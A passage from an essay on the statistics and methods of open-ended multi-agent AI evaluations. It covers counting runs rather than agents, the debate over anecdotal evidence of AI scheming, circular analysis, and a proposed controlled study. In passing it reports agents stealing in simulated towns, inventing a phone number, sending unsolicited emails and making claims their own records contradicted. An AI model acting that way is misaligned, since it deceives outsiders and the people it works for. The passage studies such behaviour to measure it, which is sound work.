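The results from ten agents in one town aren't independent, because the agents influence one another. A single theft can start a series of reprisals, and one calm agent can prevent them. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of agents, *m*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between agents in the same run. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a single run, so it is safest to count runs rather than agents.

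By this calculation, the one published run of Emergence World's Claude town, which was crime-free, can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one crime in another run. The company reports similar results in unpublished runs, which makes such a high chance unlikely, but readers can't calculate a better bound without knowing how many runs there were. Extending a run gives more information about that run but isn't a substitute for starting a new one.

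Large differences between models take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. Suppose researchers predict that model A will steal more than model B and run four towns with each. If the models were equally prone to steal, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that every A town had more thefts than every B town. But if a behaviour occurs in 30% of one model's runs and 10% of another's, researchers would need about 62 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition and counted each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

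### The dispute over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals people don't want, relies too much on striking stories. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such apt combinations would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

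A similar problem arises when a viral post is picked from a forum with millions of posts, or a famous episode from months of AI Village. Summerfield and colleagues, who don't rule out scheming, argue that the evidence about it should be good enough to guide decisions because the risks could be serious.

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used groups of language models to simulate human behaviour, including *Generative Agents* and Project Sid. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, adds that models may reproduce well-known social patterns because their training data describes them.

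Larooij and Törnberg want researchers to show that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. This matters less for AI Village, whose agents don't stand in for people. But most of the studies Larooij and Törnberg reviewed drew their conclusions from a single run, which is just as much of a problem when the agents represent only themselves.

Kapoor and colleagues defend what they call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give agents a few long, messy tasks in realistic settings and study the logs closely. They include AI Village as an example. Their main argument is that standard tests need precisely specified tasks, which developers can train models to do well on. Standard tests also miss failures that don't affect the final result. Apple approved the agent's app despite the invented phone number and a sound switch that did nothing, so a test that checked only for approval would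 have recorded a complete success.

The two sides share some authors and agree on some points. Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec co-wrote both *Lessons from a Chimp* and the paper on open-world evaluations, which Tekofsky also co-wrote. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one model than between models. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal risks. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much weight to give early, uncontrolled evidence.

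One success in an open-world evaluation can be enough to show that an agent is capable of something. Critics of these evaluations have a stronger case on judgement, because identifying a tendency requires knowing how often an agent does something and under what conditions. But researchers still need open-ended trials to learn which tendencies are worth measuring, as the invented partnerships showed.

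Some people would accept weaker evidence of scheming because waiting for proof could be disastrous. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes influence how people read the evidence encourages groupthink. This disagreement is easier to resolve if people separate what they believe from what they do about it. For example, AI Village's organisers could reasonably forbid unsolicited emails after one bad episode without knowing how often agents would send them.

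*Propensity Inference*, from the same institute, was partly a response to these criticisms. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their plans in advance and called the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because the cause might not be a difference in values. They also describe an error they call circular analysis. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario with a threat to the model until it misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become less frequent even if the threat had no effect, because they stopped adjusting when they got an unusually high result.

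To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The same problem arises when someone picks the most dramatic town from an experiment and reruns it with one change. The original town then also needs new runs without the change, because its first result is probably more extreme than usual.

### A study that could answer the question

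The Heifer episode suggests a question that a controlled study could answer: how often do agents tell outsiders things that their own records contradict, and does working in a group make this more likely? A study could have ten agents promote an online tool to charities, with volunteers playing the charities' staff. It would need the following features:

1. **Measures fixed beforehand.** The researchers publish their definition of a false claim, their main comparison and the number of runs before they start. The people who check the claims don't know which model made them.
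2. **Repeated runs.** The group starts 60 times from the same files and empty memories. The volunteers choose from a fixed set of replies, including a polite refusal like Heifer's.
3. **One model swapped at a time.** In another set of runs, one agent keeps its role and files but uses a different model, and the other nine stay the same. The comparison covers both that agent's claims and the group's, since one unreliable agent can mislead the rest.
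4. **Solo agents.** One agent does the same work with the same total budget. AI Village has tried solo agents, but only a few times.
5. **Human teams.** People get the same brief, records and deadline. Summerfield and colleagues point out that perfect behaviour is a poor standard of comparison, and people who promote a product exaggerate too.
6. **Separate tests of the rival explanations.** The researchers randomly vary the owner's instructions, the character, the layout of the prompt, the starting memory and the signs of a test. By varying these independently, they can use each run in several comparisons.
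7. **Full logs.** The researchers release every prompt, memory edit, tool call and human intervention. Kozobarich's account of how memory summaries lose doubts is a good reason to keep the earlier versions of each memory file too.

The human comparison would be the hardest to arrange, because 60 teams of ten would need 600 people. Fewer teams could still reveal a large difference. The researchers would also have to let people work long enough to forget things and consult their notes, or the comparison would favour the human teams.

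Running the agents would be expensive but not impossible. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simulation with 100,000 model calls would cost about $100 per run with GPT-4.1 at June 2025 prices. They put the cost of 1,000 runs at half a million dollars, although 1,000 runs at $100 each would cost $100,000. They also assume only 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of input per call, whereas an agent's prompt includes its instructions, memory and recent messages. With 10,000 tokens per call, the input alone would cost about $2,000 per run, or $120,000 for 60 runs of a single condition.

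Researchers could save money by first running each condition four times to look for large differences. They could then pay for 60 new runs only where a smaller difference or the absence of a rare event would matter. The first four shouldn't count towards the 60, because the researchers would have used them to choose what to study.
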